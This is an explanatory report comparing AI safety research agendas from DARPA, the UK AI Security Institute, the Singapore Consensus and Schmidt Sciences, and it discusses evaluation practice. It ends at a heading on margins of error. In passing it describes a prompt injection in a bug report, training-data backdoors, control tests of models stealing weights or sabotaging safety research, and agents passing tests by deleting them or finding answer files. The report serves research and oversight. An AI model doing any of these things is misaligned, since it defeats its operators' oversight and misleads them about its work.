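# Research agendas for evaluating, interpreting and controlling AI systems

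## What do evaluation, interpretability and control mean?

Evaluation, interpretability and control are branches of artificial intelligence (AI) research that aim to let people rely on systems whose workings they do not fully understand. Evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, to inform decisions about it. Interpretability explains why the system behaves as it does. Control keeps its actions within limits its operators set.

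Since 2025, governments, funders and groups of scientists have published research agendas for this work. One is *AI Forge*, a guide that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) issued in June 2026 for university teams seeking to join its programme. Another is the UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out priorities compiled from a meeting of more than 100 participants. The vocabulary is not settled. The AI Security Institute lists a lack of consensus on language among the weaknesses of AI evaluation, and DARPA uses "control" in a wider sense than the other two do.

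### A planner, a coder and a reviewer

Suppose a company runs an online shop and maintains its software with three language models: a planner, a coder and a reviewer. A customer complains that the shop applies a discount code twice. The planner reads the complaint and the shop's source code, then writes a plan that lists which files to change and describes how the shop should behave afterwards. The coder edits the files and runs the shop's automatic tests. The reviewer reads the edit and either returns it with comments or approves it. Approved edits go to the live shop.

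Bengio and colleagues define a model as a computer program, often produced by automatic learning from data, that takes inputs and generates outputs. A language model outputs text. On its own, the coder could write out a repair but could not open a file. The harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and limits, and carries out the commands the model writes. An agent is a model that runs in a loop, taking a step, receiving the result and choosing the next step.

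A multi-agent system is a group of agents that use one another's outputs as inputs or act in the same environment. Bengio and colleagues treat teams that serve one user separately from agents that serve different users. A team that serves one user, like the one in the shop, needs safe delegation and reliable communication. Agents that serve different users, such as trading agents working for rival investors, must also cope with competition and might collude.

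Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has described a system of this kind, with a planner, a "generator" that writes code and an "evaluator" that clicks through the running application and grades it. InfoQ's *Anthropic Designs Three-Agent Harness Supports Long-Running Full-Stack AI Development* (2026) presented the design to a wider audience of programmers in April. The agents communicate by writing files for one another to read. The engineer who built the system kept the planner away from technical detail because he or she worried that an early mistake would affect everything the generator did later. In early runs, the evaluator found real faults but dismissed them as minor and approved the work.

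The same engineer gave Claude Opus 4.5 an identical one-sentence request for a video-game maker in two set-ups. As a single agent, the model produced a game in which nothing responded to the player. In the three-agent harness, it produced a game the engineer could play, at more than twenty times the cost. This is a single comparison, judged by the harness's designer, but the model was the same both times, so the difference came from the set-up. That is why El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, count the harness as part of what a test of an agent measures.

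### Three researchers look at the shop

An evaluator would start from a decision the shop's owner has to make, such as whether approved edits may go live overnight unsupervised. She might collect a hundred old bug reports, run the whole system on each from a fresh copy of the code, and count how many bugs it fixes without introducing new ones. She would check the shop itself, because the coder's message that it has fixed the bug could be wrong. She would also record which models, instructions and tools she used, because the result may no longer hold if the owner later swaps the reviewer for a cheaper model.

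If the repair to the discount code also removed a check that stops prices from falling below zero, an interpretability researcher would want to know why. The plan may have left the check out, the coder may have misread a correct plan, or the reviewer may have noticed the deletion and let it pass. DARPA describes this as a move from asking why a model produced a particular token (a word or piece of a word) to asking why a system took a particular sequence of actions. Researchers can look for the answer in the numbers a model computes on the way to an output, or in the record of what each agent read and wrote. Either way, a convincing explanation has to be causal. If the plan's wording caused the deletion, changing that wording and running the system again should preserve the check.

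A control researcher would ask, if the coder wrote a hidden flaw into the shop and the reviewer approved it, how much damage could follow before someone stopped it. They would look at what the harness lets each agent access. The coder might work on a copy of the shop with no access to customers' card details. A monitor might flag any edit to the login page. A person might have to approve edits to the payment code, while small layout changes go through without approval. DARPA suggests matching checks to risk in this way because checking every action before it happens would slow a large system too much.

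None of these answers can replace another. If the evaluator finds that the system repairs 95 of the 100 bugs cleanly, the owner still does not know whether the five failures share a cause, or what the worst of them could have affected. The owner could also fully understand one failure without knowing how often the system fails. Tight limits do not ensure that a system is useful, since a coding system that may not edit anything is safe but cannot repair bugs.

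The findings still inform one another. DARPA wants an alarm from a monitor to trigger interpretability tools that generate testable hypotheses about the cause. It also wants assurance cases to combine test results with explanations, monitoring and containment. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

A hostile customer could also write a bug report that contains instructions for the shop's planner, such as to email the customer list to an outside address. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working as intended under deliberate attack, and DARPA gives it its own programme, alongside interpretability and control. If the planner cannot tell the owner's instructions from a stranger's, the customer's attack works even when the planner's aims are sound.

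### Measurement and evaluation

Measurement assigns a number with a known error, while evaluation judges a system for a purpose, so one measurement can support opposite judgements. El Filali and Bedar take an agent that rebooks flights and succeeds 70% of the time. If a person can look at three attempts and keep the best, the chance that at least one is right is 1 − 0.3³, or about 97%. If the agent has to serve three customers in a row by itself, the chance that all three go well is 0.7³, or about 34%. Both calculations assume that one failure does not make the next more likely. The agent and its measured success rate are the same in both cases, and only the job differs. In the shop, a 70% success rate might be welcome while a programmer picks among the coder's drafts, but alarming once edits go live overnight.

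Evaluation also differs from risk assessment. El Filali and Bedar describe risk assessment as deciding in advance what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what is unacceptable, and evaluation as finding out whether those things happen, and how often. For example, the owner who rules that card numbers must never leak has assessed a risk, while running the system to see whether an edit exposes them is an evaluation.

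### Capability and propensity

A capability is something a system can do, while a propensity is something it tends to do. The coder may well be able to write a security hole that the reviewer would miss, since that takes a skill close to the one it needs for finding such holes. Whether it ever does so unasked is a question of propensity.

Capabilities and propensities call for different tests. Testers look for a capability by improving the instructions, adding tools and sometimes training the model further. The AI Security Institute has a line of research devoted to this, because models often do not show all they can do without such help. Testers measure a propensity by counting how often the system behaves in a given way under conditions close to ordinary use. In one test, the AI Security Institute collected requests for help with crimes such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a larger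 set, and put them to a range of models. Another language model graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies indicates a high propensity to comply. The test did not measure how much the advice would help a criminal, which is a question about capability.

A test that reveals a capability shows that the system has it, but a test that reveals nothing is much weaker evidence that the capability is absent. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat the worst behaviour that testers find as a lower bound on the worst possible. Rare propensities are also hard to catch because they may not appear in a limited number of trials. If the coder slipped a flaw into one edit in a thousand, a test of a hundred edits would miss it about nine times in ten.

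### Control and alignment

An aligned system does not attempt harmful acts, because its aims match what its developers and users intend, while a controlled system cannot complete such acts, whatever its aims. The AI Security Institute says that AI systems should either "not attempt to cause catastrophic events" or be unable to. An aligned coding system would not tamper with the payment code even if nobody read its edits. A controlled one might try, but a locked file, a monitor or a human reviewer would stop it.

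The case for working on control is that it does not require knowing a model's aims, which nobody can currently state with confidence. Bengio and colleagues note that scientists largely do not understand what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have, and that alignment research therefore concentrates in practice on behaviour. Good behaviour is weak evidence about aims, because a monitor cannot distinguish an AI coder that behaves well only when the monitor is running from one that always behaves well.

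The argument against relying on control alone is that AI systems may get better at evading it. The AI Security Institute reports that leading developers use only minimal control measures. It thinks these are arguably enough for current models but does not expect them to work on far more capable ones, so it also funds alignment research.

DARPA defines AI control more broadly, as techniques for building systems "that reliably execute human intent", including work on models that recognise the limits of their own competence and stop to ask for guidance. Much of this counts as alignment under the British definitions. The narrower sense of control (limits, monitoring and intervention) is more useful for distinguishing it from alignment, because restricting a coding system's access to a file fails in different ways from making the system trustworthy.

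### What a research agenda is, and why governments write them

A research agenda is a published list of questions that its publisher hopes will direct money and effort. The AI Security Institute says it published its agenda to spur other research bodies into action and encourage funding. DARPA tells university teams which problems their proposals should address, and plans to revise the list every six months. Companies are not required to follow either agenda.

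A law is binding. For example, Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act obliges certain providers of general-purpose models to evaluate them with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". A safety standard sets out how to do a task so that outsiders can check the result. In the United States the nearest equivalent is a voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which calls for documented test sets, metrics and tools. A company's safety policy is a promise about its own conduct. It often sets thresholds and commits the company to adding certain protections if tests show that a model has reached a certain dangerous ability. The company can also revise its policy, and Bengio and colleagues note that some developers have recently done so when models crossed earlier thresholds or when regulations took effect.

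Laws and standards depend on the research that agendas call for, because a legislature can require state-of-the-art methods but researchers have to develop them. El Filali and Bedar point out that neither the AI Act nor the American framework specifies what a sufficient evaluation consists of.

Governments took an interest partly because developers cannot reliably say why a model gave a particular output. They can record every number the model computed, but that record doesn't explain the output. According to DARPA, many current methods show only that some feature of the input or the model mattered, but an official who has to answer for a decision needs to know what caused it.

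Models also now act for hours with little supervision. The coding runs that Anthropic described lasted several hours and built complete applications without human intervention. Bengio and colleagues report a further change in 2026, with developers using their newest models throughout their own organisations before anyone outside sees them, including to automate safety testing and oversight. This makes it harder for a company to tell whether its own checks work.

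None of this shows that public money has to fill the gap. Companies have their own reasons to want reliable products, and Bengio and colleagues find that almost all developers already do some testing of capabilities, though its rigour varies greatly. DARPA argues more narrowly that military and intelligence users need systems that work in life-or-death situations and do not leak data between classification levels, and that the research behind such systems has no immediate commercial payoff. An online shop, by contrast, can tolerate an AI coder that occasionally fails and has its edits reversed the next morning. DARPA is making the case for its own programme, but its argument is at least specific.

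## Who sets the research agendas, and what do they ask for?

The White House helped choose DARPA's three subjects. In July 2025 its *America's AI Action Plan* recommended that DARPA lead a technology programme on interpretability, control and adversarial robustness, with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) as partners. The NSF funds university research. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works with companies on testing their AI systems.

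### From the White House to AI Forge

According to Breaking Defense's *How the Pentagon plays into Trump’s sprawling artificial intelligence ‘Action Plan’*, about 19 of the plan's recommendations named the Department of Defense, and none had the force of an order. The White House presented AI as a race that the United States had to win, chiefly against China. It put the DARPA programme under a heading on interpretability, control and robustness, next to a proposal for "hackathons" in which outside experts would attack government AI systems and report the weaknesses. Elsewhere, the plan recommended building an ecosystem for evaluating AI.

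CAISI had recently grown out of the US AI Safety Institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick planned to turn into industry's main contact in government for testing commercial AI (NIST, 2025). By October 2026 it had been renamed, as the title of NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* shows. The description of its role had barely changed, except that "SI systems" had replaced "AI systems".

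In January 2026 DARPA held a workshop to turn the three subjects into research problems. Participants came from eight leading AI companies, which DARPA's report does not name, and from government, including the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. DARPA says they reached consensus on the problems. It also consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. Its descriptions of the workshop do not mention any university researchers.

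On 1 June 2026 DARPA released the finished list and gave universities until 22 June to describe what research they could do. It received nearly 130 responses, which it took as proof of nationwide demand for the programme. The responses are good evidence that universities want to take part, but weak evidence that they would have chosen the same problems, because DARPA asked only about their capabilities.

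The list has 15 challenges in three groups, which DARPA calls thrusts. The titles here are shortened.

| Interpretability | Control | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Causal explanations that predict a model's behaviour | Models that operators can verifiably steer | Resilience to compromised training data |
| Tracing failures over long runs without seeing inside the model | Provenance of models, data and code | Defence of interactive AI against adaptive attackers |
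| Automated interpretability at scale | Secure sandboxes for agents | Active defence of multi-agent systems |
| Interpretability of agents | Intervention while a system runs | Security of systems that keep learning |
| Evaluation of AI systems for scientific discovery | Predictive evaluation for mission assurance | Credible benchmarks for robustness |

Each thrust ends with a challenge about evaluation, which has no thrust of its own because the Action Plan did not include it among the programme's three subjects.

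### Building systems that withstand attack

In the adversarial robustness thrust, DARPA assumes a "thinking adversary" who studies a system and changes tactics when a defence works. The adversary can attack before anyone has used the system, by tampering with its training data. An attacker who plants files on public websites might create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when triggered. For example, the online shop's coder might write sound software except when a file mentions a particular supplier.

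DARPA considers a full audit of internet-scale training data probably impossible. It also says that a small, constant number of manipulated files can be enough to poison a model, so collecting more clean data does not weaken the attack. It therefore asks researchers to limit the damage, for example by capping how much any suspect portion of the data can influence the model, devising training methods that resist poisoning, or building tests that reveal a backdoor's effects even when nobody can find the files that caused it.

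Once a system is running, an attacker can probe it repeatedly and learn from each reply, and an AI attacker could send thousands of probes a second. DARPA wants researchers to model such an attacker's knowledge and goals over a long campaign, and to build defences that use the model to recognise probing and respond in proportion. It would count the work as a success if attacks required more resources while the system stayed usable. It sets a stricter standard for multi-agent systems, which it wants to make "architecturally incapable" of being manipulated into catastrophic failure.

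In its challenge on continual learning, DARPA takes the more debatable position that the benefits outweigh the risks. A system that learns from a live stream of data is always open to attack, because an attacker can feed it slightly misleading examples for months. DARPA accepts that developers could instead retrain a model at intervals, but considers this often too slow for military use. It offers no measurements to show that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks. It requests research to help systems distinguish a real change in the world from planted data and remove bad examples without retraining from scratch.

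The last challenge in the thrust is measurement. Red teams, which attack AI systems on the owners' behalf, tend to use different methods, so an official who has to certify a system can't easily compare their results. DARPA asks for a shared classification of attacks, common measures of performance against an attacker who adapts, and testbeds that turn a one-off finding into a test others can repeat.

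DARPA is mostly concerned with enemies who attack the operator's system, while the AI Security Institute also worries about users who misuse it. The institute's safeguards team tries to break the protections that stop people from getting help with serious crimes or attacks. It also published AgentHarm, a benchmark that measures whether agents refuse harmful tasks. The team found leading models surprisingly willing to carry out such tasks, even without any trick to get round their training. It also studies open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and alter. DARPA's list has no challenge devoted to these models, although their existing protections are weak. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, reported that a few dozen steps of further training on harmful data could often undo those protections.

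### The second AI Forge list

DARPA's six-month schedule pointed to a revision in December 2026, but by early October GovSignals, which hosts the programme's online portal, was already showing a list for the second round with nine challenges in four thrusts. DARPA has closed the first round, which used the original 15 challenges.

The new thrust, AI assurance, includes one challenge on verifying scientific results that exceed human expertise and another on maintaining the case for trusting a system as conditions change. Both closely resemble earlier evaluation challenges that DARPA had listed under interpretability and control. Interpretability now covers predicting failures early and establishing what caused them. Control covers enforcing limits on what agents may do, checking that operators can still steer them when objectives change, and controlling AI systems that do research and development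 on their own. The first report mentioned an AI scientist that behaved dangerously only as an example of what a sandbox might have to contain.

The number of robustness challenges has fallen from five to two, one on adaptive adversaries and one on keeping systems secure and available after a compromise. Multi-agent systems, training data and continual learning no longer appear in the titles. The new titles are broad enough to cover work on any of these, but there is no longer a challenge specifically about how agents subvert one another.

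### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute, which the British government set up in November 2023, organises most of its agenda by the harm it wants to prevent. It lists six risk domains:

- cyber misuse, such as attacks on critical infrastructure
- dual-use science, meaning scientific skill that can also serve an attacker
- criminal misuse, such as fraud
- autonomous systems that cause harm without meaningful human oversight
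- societal resilience, which includes overreliance on AI and markets made unstable by many interacting agents
- human influence, meaning manipulation and deception of people by AI

The institute prioritises risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, that the most advanced models make worse, and that a government body is well placed to address. In each domain it works out how an attack or accident might unfold, identifies the abilities a model would need, and builds tests for them. For cyber misuse it had more than 80 automated tests when it wrote the agenda. Specialists also test models by hand, because automated tests often underestimate what a skilled attacker could get a model to do.

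A team on the science of evaluations checks whether such tests can be trusted. The institute wants the team to assess the quality of measurements independently, including the institute's own. Long agent tasks are expensive, and testers may have only a few runs on which to judge a model, so the team is exploring statistical methods that also use information from related tasks and earlier models. It also hopes to predict what a new model can do before anyone tests it, and to develop diagnostic tools that show more about a run than whether the agent succeeded.

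In the second half of the agenda, the institute turns from measuring risks to reducing them. Its control team focuses on AI systems that developers use inside their own companies, where a model may have access to sensitive code and infrastructure. The team simulates those workplaces and tests whether a model can do its assigned job while secretly stealing a model's weights (the numbers that define it), stealing secrets such as passwords, starting an unauthorised copy of an AI system, or sabotaging safety research. It also wants studies of real people reviewing an AI system's code, since earlier experiments mostly used language models instead.

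The alignment team has a longer horizon. It asks how to make far more capable AI systems honest, reasoning that people could then use them to help with the rest of the research. It is looking for what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a system has some property, such as honesty, if its training has fully converged, meaning that further training would no longer change the result. The proofs do not establish that training has converged, so the team needs separate evidence for that.

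One method the institute studies is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a weaker judge decides. A dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so tangled that an honest opponent would need an impractically long time to find the flaw. The institute is optimistic about solving this known problem, though perhaps only under strict assumptions. It also concedes that honesty would not be enough, because an honest AI researcher can still be wrong.

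UKRI, the UK's public research funder, treats responsible and trustworthy AI as one of six priorities in a national framework that also covers skills, computing infrastructure and business growth. Its goals for 2031 include validated systems working in regulated sectors, with demonstrable safety and fairness. The institute's more specialised agenda lists technical questions that a researcher could take up, but UKRI offers few of these.

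### The Singapore Consensus

The Singapore Consensus of 2026 followed an earlier one by Song, Xue and colleagues from May 2025. A planning committee of eight scientists from universities and institutes in China, Singapore, Canada and the United States wrote a draft. More than 100 people from 11 countries discussed it in Singapore on 26 April 2025, and the writers revised it over several rounds of comments. Song and colleagues describe the result as a synthesis of points of broad consensus and mention no vote. The contributors took part as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers or governments.

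The contributors nonetheless came from a wider range of public bodies than DARPA's workshop drew on. The table gives examples from the list of names.

| Place | Government bodies and AI safety institutes | Universities and research institutes |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | EU AI Office; France's INESIA | Inria |
| Canada | None listed | Mila; Vector Institute |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | None listed |
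| Singapore | Ministry of Digital Development and Information; Singapore AI Safety Institute | National University of Singapore; Nanyang Technological University |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | None listed |
| China | None listed | Tsinghua University; Chinese Academy of Sciences; Shanghai AI Laboratory |

People from the UK institute, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also took part. Nobody on the list came from a US federal agency, although the writers drew on NIST's guidance.

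Song and colleagues divide technical safety research into three areas: risk assessment, development and control. Risk assessment covers estimating how likely and how severe a harm is. Development covers specifying what a system should do, building it to that specification and verifying the result. Control covers monitoring the system and intervening once it exists, as well as tracking AI across society and preparing institutions for accidents. The aim is defence in depth, so that later layers can catch what earlier ones miss.

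The boundary between development and control depends on what counts as the system. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons is a control on a language model, but if the filter is part of the product, building it is part of development. Interpretability falls under development, as a way to verify a system, whereas DARPA makes it a separate research area. Neither arrangement is wrong, but anyone comparing funding by category could easily count the same project twice.

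The contributors did not need to agree on how dangerous AI is, because people who disagree about the risk can still want better ways to assess it. Song and colleagues note that experts disagree widely about losing control of AI systems within several years, with some calling it implausible and others likely. The writers also looked for work that competitors would gain from sharing, and compared it to the safety information that Boeing and Airbus exchange. Records of serious incidents might be suitable for sharing. Methods for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities are harder to share, because they could help someone use those abilities.

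Song and colleagues based much of their text on the 2025 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and 33 governments backed. That report and its 2026 successor review what scientists know about the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and where experts disagree. An agenda can start from the gaps in such a review, but its writers still have to decide which gaps deserve funding first.

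### Schmidt Sciences

*The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) sets out what Schmidt Sciences, a private philanthropy, would like to fund this year. Most of it concerns misalignment. The foundation compares today's AI development to alchemy because developers add data and computing power and hope that good behaviour will emerge.

The first aim of Schmidt Sciences' agenda is to understand and forecast misalignment. A model trained to be helpful may learn to seek approval instead, because the two look alike in training. Schmidt Sciences asks how researchers could detect this inside a model, and whether early signs could warn of it before release.

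The second aim is to develop measurements and remedies that still work when conditions change. The foundation wants tests that measure what they are meant to measure, predict behaviour in real use, and stay informative when developers train models to pass them. It also wants remedies that change what a model has learned, since a model can learn to give better answers in familiar situations while its aims stay the same.

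The third aim concerns cases where people cannot check an AI system's work. The system may know more than its supervisor, or several systems may interact in ways no single observer can follow. Schmidt Sciences asks a separate set of questions about interacting agents, including how they might collude and how one agent's failure spreads to others.

The foundation will not fund searches for jailbreaks (prompts that get past a model's safeguards) unless the work advances the basic science of robustness. It also excludes safeguards such as input filters, general capability tests with no clear link to safety, and direct tests of dangerous weapons knowledge that require security clearance. Some of this excluded work is central to the AI Security Institute's agenda. The foundation sends projects that deal only with interpretability to a separate programme.

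### How the agendas differ

| Agenda | Who took part | Harm that comes first | What it leaves out | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forge (first list) | AI companies; defence and intelligence officials | Failure of a mission | Problems with an immediate commercial payoff | Every six months; second list out by October 2026 |
| AI Security Institute | Government and security partners; AI developers | Misuse and loss of control | Details of dual-use science; other sensitive work | No fixed date |
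| Singapore Consensus (2025) | More than 100 people from 11 countries | No ranking | Policy research | New edition in 2026 |
| Schmidt Sciences | Experts from universities, industry and nonprofits | Misalignment, including loss of control | Policy, fairness, model safeguards | Priorities set for 2026 |

The harm an organisation most wants to prevent affects how it would have researchers respond to the same fault. Suppose an agent sends confidential files to the wrong place. DARPA wants to stop information from crossing between classification levels while the mission continues, so it would favour a better sandbox. The AI Security Institute would ask whether an agent could deliberately steal a model's weights and evade the monitors. Schmidt Sciences would be more interested in what the agent learned in training that led it to send the files.

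Harm to society receives the least attention in these agendas. The AI Security Institute devotes two domains to it, and Song and colleagues call for studies of AI's effects on work, inequality and mental health. None of DARPA's 15 challenges addresses it, and Schmidt Sciences will not fund research on fairness and bias unless it bears on the agenda's other questions. These limits are reasonable for a defence agency and a foundation with a narrow purpose, but someone who studies discrimination by AI hiring tools, for example, would find little support in these agendas.

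The field moves fast, so it matters how often each body revises its agenda. DARPA revises its list often enough to respond to new systems within months, but a team may see the challenge it is working on merged or renamed before its project ends. The AI Security Institute calls its agenda a snapshot and says its list of risks may change. It treated societal resilience as a new activity for 2025, so some of its plans may already be out of date.

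These texts are not independent, so their overlap is weaker evidence that they have found the right problems than independent agreement would be. Song and colleagues drew on earlier priority lists from the UK institute, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and NIST, and their contributors included someone from Schmidt Sciences. Many of the same people have commented on one another's lists.

### Should companies help to choose the questions?

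AI companies helped shape most of these agendas. DARPA gave them the most formal role by including them in the workshop where it decided on its challenges.

The practical case for including AI companies is that they have the largest models, the computing power to run them and the most direct experience of how they fail. DARPA's programme manager, Matthew Marge, argues that some research needs both that scale and deep work on military problems, and is hard to do in a company or a university alone. In NSF's announcement, assistant director Erwin Gianchandani adds that the intelligence agencies can supply real uses to work on. Companies may also be readier to adopt a solution if they helped to frame the problem. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, welcomes the programme for a similar reason, calling talks between government, universities and industry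 a crucial step towards getting alignment research into government and military systems.

The objection is that companies have a stake in how strictly others judge their products. DARPA tells them that if they join, they can "help shape the verification infrastructure" for the next generation of AI systems. A company could use that influence to steer the checks towards problems it has already solved, or away from findings that would delay a sale. It is also odd to give companies such a large say in which problems matter most when DARPA itself says they neglect these problems, and when university researchers see the list only once it is finished.

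The other agendas also give reasons for caution. Song and colleagues want outside evaluators to test models without developers knowing exactly which tests they run, partly because developers might otherwise game the tests. Schmidt Sciences asks how to evaluate a model when its developer knows more about it than the evaluator does, and under what conditions a developer has an incentive to reveal what it knows.

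DARPA's list shows no obvious sign of capture. Solving the provenance challenge, for example, would let customers see what had changed since a system's last version and which parts an AI had written, information that suppliers might well prefer to keep to themselves. But DARPA published only the workshop's outcome, not a record of what each side proposed or opposed, so outsiders cannot tell which problems were dropped or at whose request.

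It matters a great deal whether companies that help choose the research questions also influence the answers. Companies could describe the problems they meet and provide access to their models, while someone else writes the tests and decides what counts as a pass. The AI Security Institute works partly in this way. It acts as a technical partner to developers and helps them fix weaknesses, but it designs its own tests and has a separate team to question the results. However well it designs those tests, its independence is limited because it needs developers' cooperation to test a model before release.

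## How can test scores become reliable measurements?

Suppose the online shop's planner, coder and reviewer repair 70 of the evaluator's hundred old bugs. The owner wants to conclude that the system repairs 70% of bugs. Whether that conclusion is justified depends on what the evaluator counted as a repair, which bugs she collected, which harness she ran, how many attempts she allowed, who or what graded the results, and how she turned a hundred results into one number. Collecting more bugs would reduce some of the errors introduced at these steps but not others.

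The agendas ask researchers to control these errors. The AI Security Institute criticizes AI evaluators for "immature measurement tools and protocols" and haphazard data analysis, and wants them to support their claims with experiments. The Singapore Consensus of 2025 calls for better metrology, the science of measurement, so that results are precise and repeatable. For its robustness benchmarks, DARPA borrows tests of credibility from cybersecurity, which require results to be repeatable, measure the right thing and hold up under stress within stated assumptions.

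Two sets of guidance from 2026 go into more practical detail. In January, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft guide, AI 800-2, mainly for technical staff who test language models and agents. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, made up of nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice* (2026) in July. This guide is for outside evaluators who run tests that other people have written.

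### What the test measures

A construct is a property that a tester wants to measure but can't observe directly, such as skill at repairing software. The tester has to infer it from how the system performs on tasks. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures that property rather than something else. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises testers to define the construct before running any tests, state what they have left out, and measure its component skills separately. For example, a rambling complaint from one of the shop's customers tests reading as well as programming. If the evaluator also gave the system a clear technical description of each bug, she could see whether it lacked reading or programming skill.

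The chemistry benchmark DualChem shows how a benchmark's tasks can differ from the construct being studied. CAISI and the company Scale AI developed its 600 questions, which cover chemistry that could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested about 30 leading models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly, and the best scored roughly 67%. Scale's research lead said the team wanted to study how much "uplift", or help beyond what the person already knows, a novice could get from a model. But accuracy on chemistry questions is only indirect evidence of uplift, because a novice may misunderstand a correct answer or could have found it with a search engine. The direct test is to give some people the model and others only the internet, then compare their results. In November, CAISI released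 a draft on measuring uplift, with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and asked for public comments.

### Which tasks go into the test

A benchmark is a sample of all the tasks the evaluator cares about. Suppose she tests an AI system on a hundred bugs from a shop's software, all from last winter, when the shop was replacing its checkout. Her score would measure how well the system repairs checkout code. Adding a hundred more bugs from the same winter would make the score more precise but no more relevant to the rest of the shop's software.

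Developers also train models on public text that can include a benchmark's questions and solutions. Testers call this contamination, and it can raise a score without any gain in skill. The Chinese developer Z.ai said that its GLM-5.2 model scored roughly between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. But when CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on a software benchmark that it had built and kept uncontaminated, the model did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6. Contamination could explain the difference, but CAISI's tasks may also have required somewhat different skills, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two explanations.

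Keeping test questions secret helps make scores reliable. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on datasets their developers cannot see, starting with models that handle both images and text. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* reports that specialists can submit data from their own fields, and that developers learn how their models compare without getting the data to train on.

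A test can also be too easy. Once the best systems solve nearly every task, the benchmark is saturated, and a better system can't score much higher. Suppose one version of the shop's system can repair 97% of bugs and another 99.9%. On a test of 100 bugs, the weaker version would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty, and the two scores would typically differ by only three bugs. Harder tasks leave room for improvement, but they tend to be longer and more expensive to write and run, so a tester gets fewer of them for the same money.

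### Getting the system's best performance

A low score may mean only that the tester did not draw out a skill the system has, which testers call eliciting it. Elicitation can involve giving the model better instructions, extra tools or more time to reason, or rebuilding the harness. In Anthropic's video-game comparison, a tester who had tried only the single agent would have badly underestimated the model.

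The AI Security Institute checks its elicitation against public benchmarks. When it wrote its agenda, its agent had the best result known on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and ranked third among general-purpose agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repairs. When the institute finds that a model cannot do something, a poor harness is therefore a less likely explanation, although a harness tuned for public tasks may work less well on secret ones. The institute also wants to estimate how much money and expertise other people would need to reach the same performance, since a lone criminal may get far less out of a model than a team of specialists can.

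Elicitation can also push a score too high. If the evaluator tries twenty sets of instructions on the same hundred bugs and reports the best result, she has partly selected for luck. The network considers this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends dividing the tasks into three sets: two to five tasks for early exploration, about 70–80% for tuning, and the remaining 20–30%, which nobody should look at beforehand, for a single final test.

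Comparing models fairly is also difficult. Giving every model the same instructions may favour whichever model they happen to suit, but if the tester tailors the instructions to each model, part of the difference in scores may come from how much work went into each one. The network's answer is to keep the grading constant and choose the rest according to the test's purpose. An owner who will use one fixed set of instructions should test with that set, while an agency looking for dangerous abilities should try to get the best performance from each model.

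Scores can even depend on which company runs the model. Two providers can offer nominally the same model with different limits on how much text it can take in, or with its numbers rounded to save computing power. The network suggests running a few tasks first and comparing the results with the developer's published scores, since a large discrepancy may come from a fault in the set-up.

### Attempts and graders

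Testers often report pass@k, the share of tasks that a system solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose the shop's system always repairs 70 of the bugs and never repairs the other 30. Its pass@5 is 70%, the same as its single-attempt score. If it instead has a 70% chance of repairing each bug, and the attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. Readers need both scores to see that the two systems do equally well on average in a single attempt but differ greatly when allowed five. A high pass@5 is also of little use to the owner unless he can tell which of the five attempts worked.

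Then someone has to decide whether each repair worked. Automatic tests can do this for software with little effort, but they check only what their author thought to check. They might confirm that the discount applies once but fail to detect that the page now takes a minute to load. The network warns that wanting to automate grading can lead testers to measure whatever a machine can score easily.

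The best automatic graders for written answers are language models, and their mistakes do not average out. Suppose a grader passes 95% of good bug repairs but also 20% of bad ones. A system that truly repairs 70% of bugs would score 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20%, or 72.5%, and one that repairs 40% would score 50%. The grader raises both scores and narrows the gap between them from 30 points to 22.5, and testing more bugs would not fix this. Testers can correct for these errors by having people grade a random sample too. With prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that the network mentions, the tester averages all the machine's grades and corrects the result by the average error found in the sample that people checked. The corrected score is less biased, but its margin of error has to include the uncertainty of the correction.

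Answer keys can also be wrong. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes grading errors in τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks. An agent that solved an affected task, and was confident it had, looked both wrong and overconfident. When the researchers kept only tasks with verified answers, almost every agent's scores for predicting its own success improved. They concluded that faulty keys distort reliability measures more than they distort accuracy.

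Agents sometimes pass a test without doing the work. The network lists cases such as searching for the answers online, deleting a failing test, and finding a solution file left on the computer. It recommends cutting off internet access where the task does not need it and reading the records of the agent's actions, because a total score does not show how the agent passed.

### How far off could 70% be?

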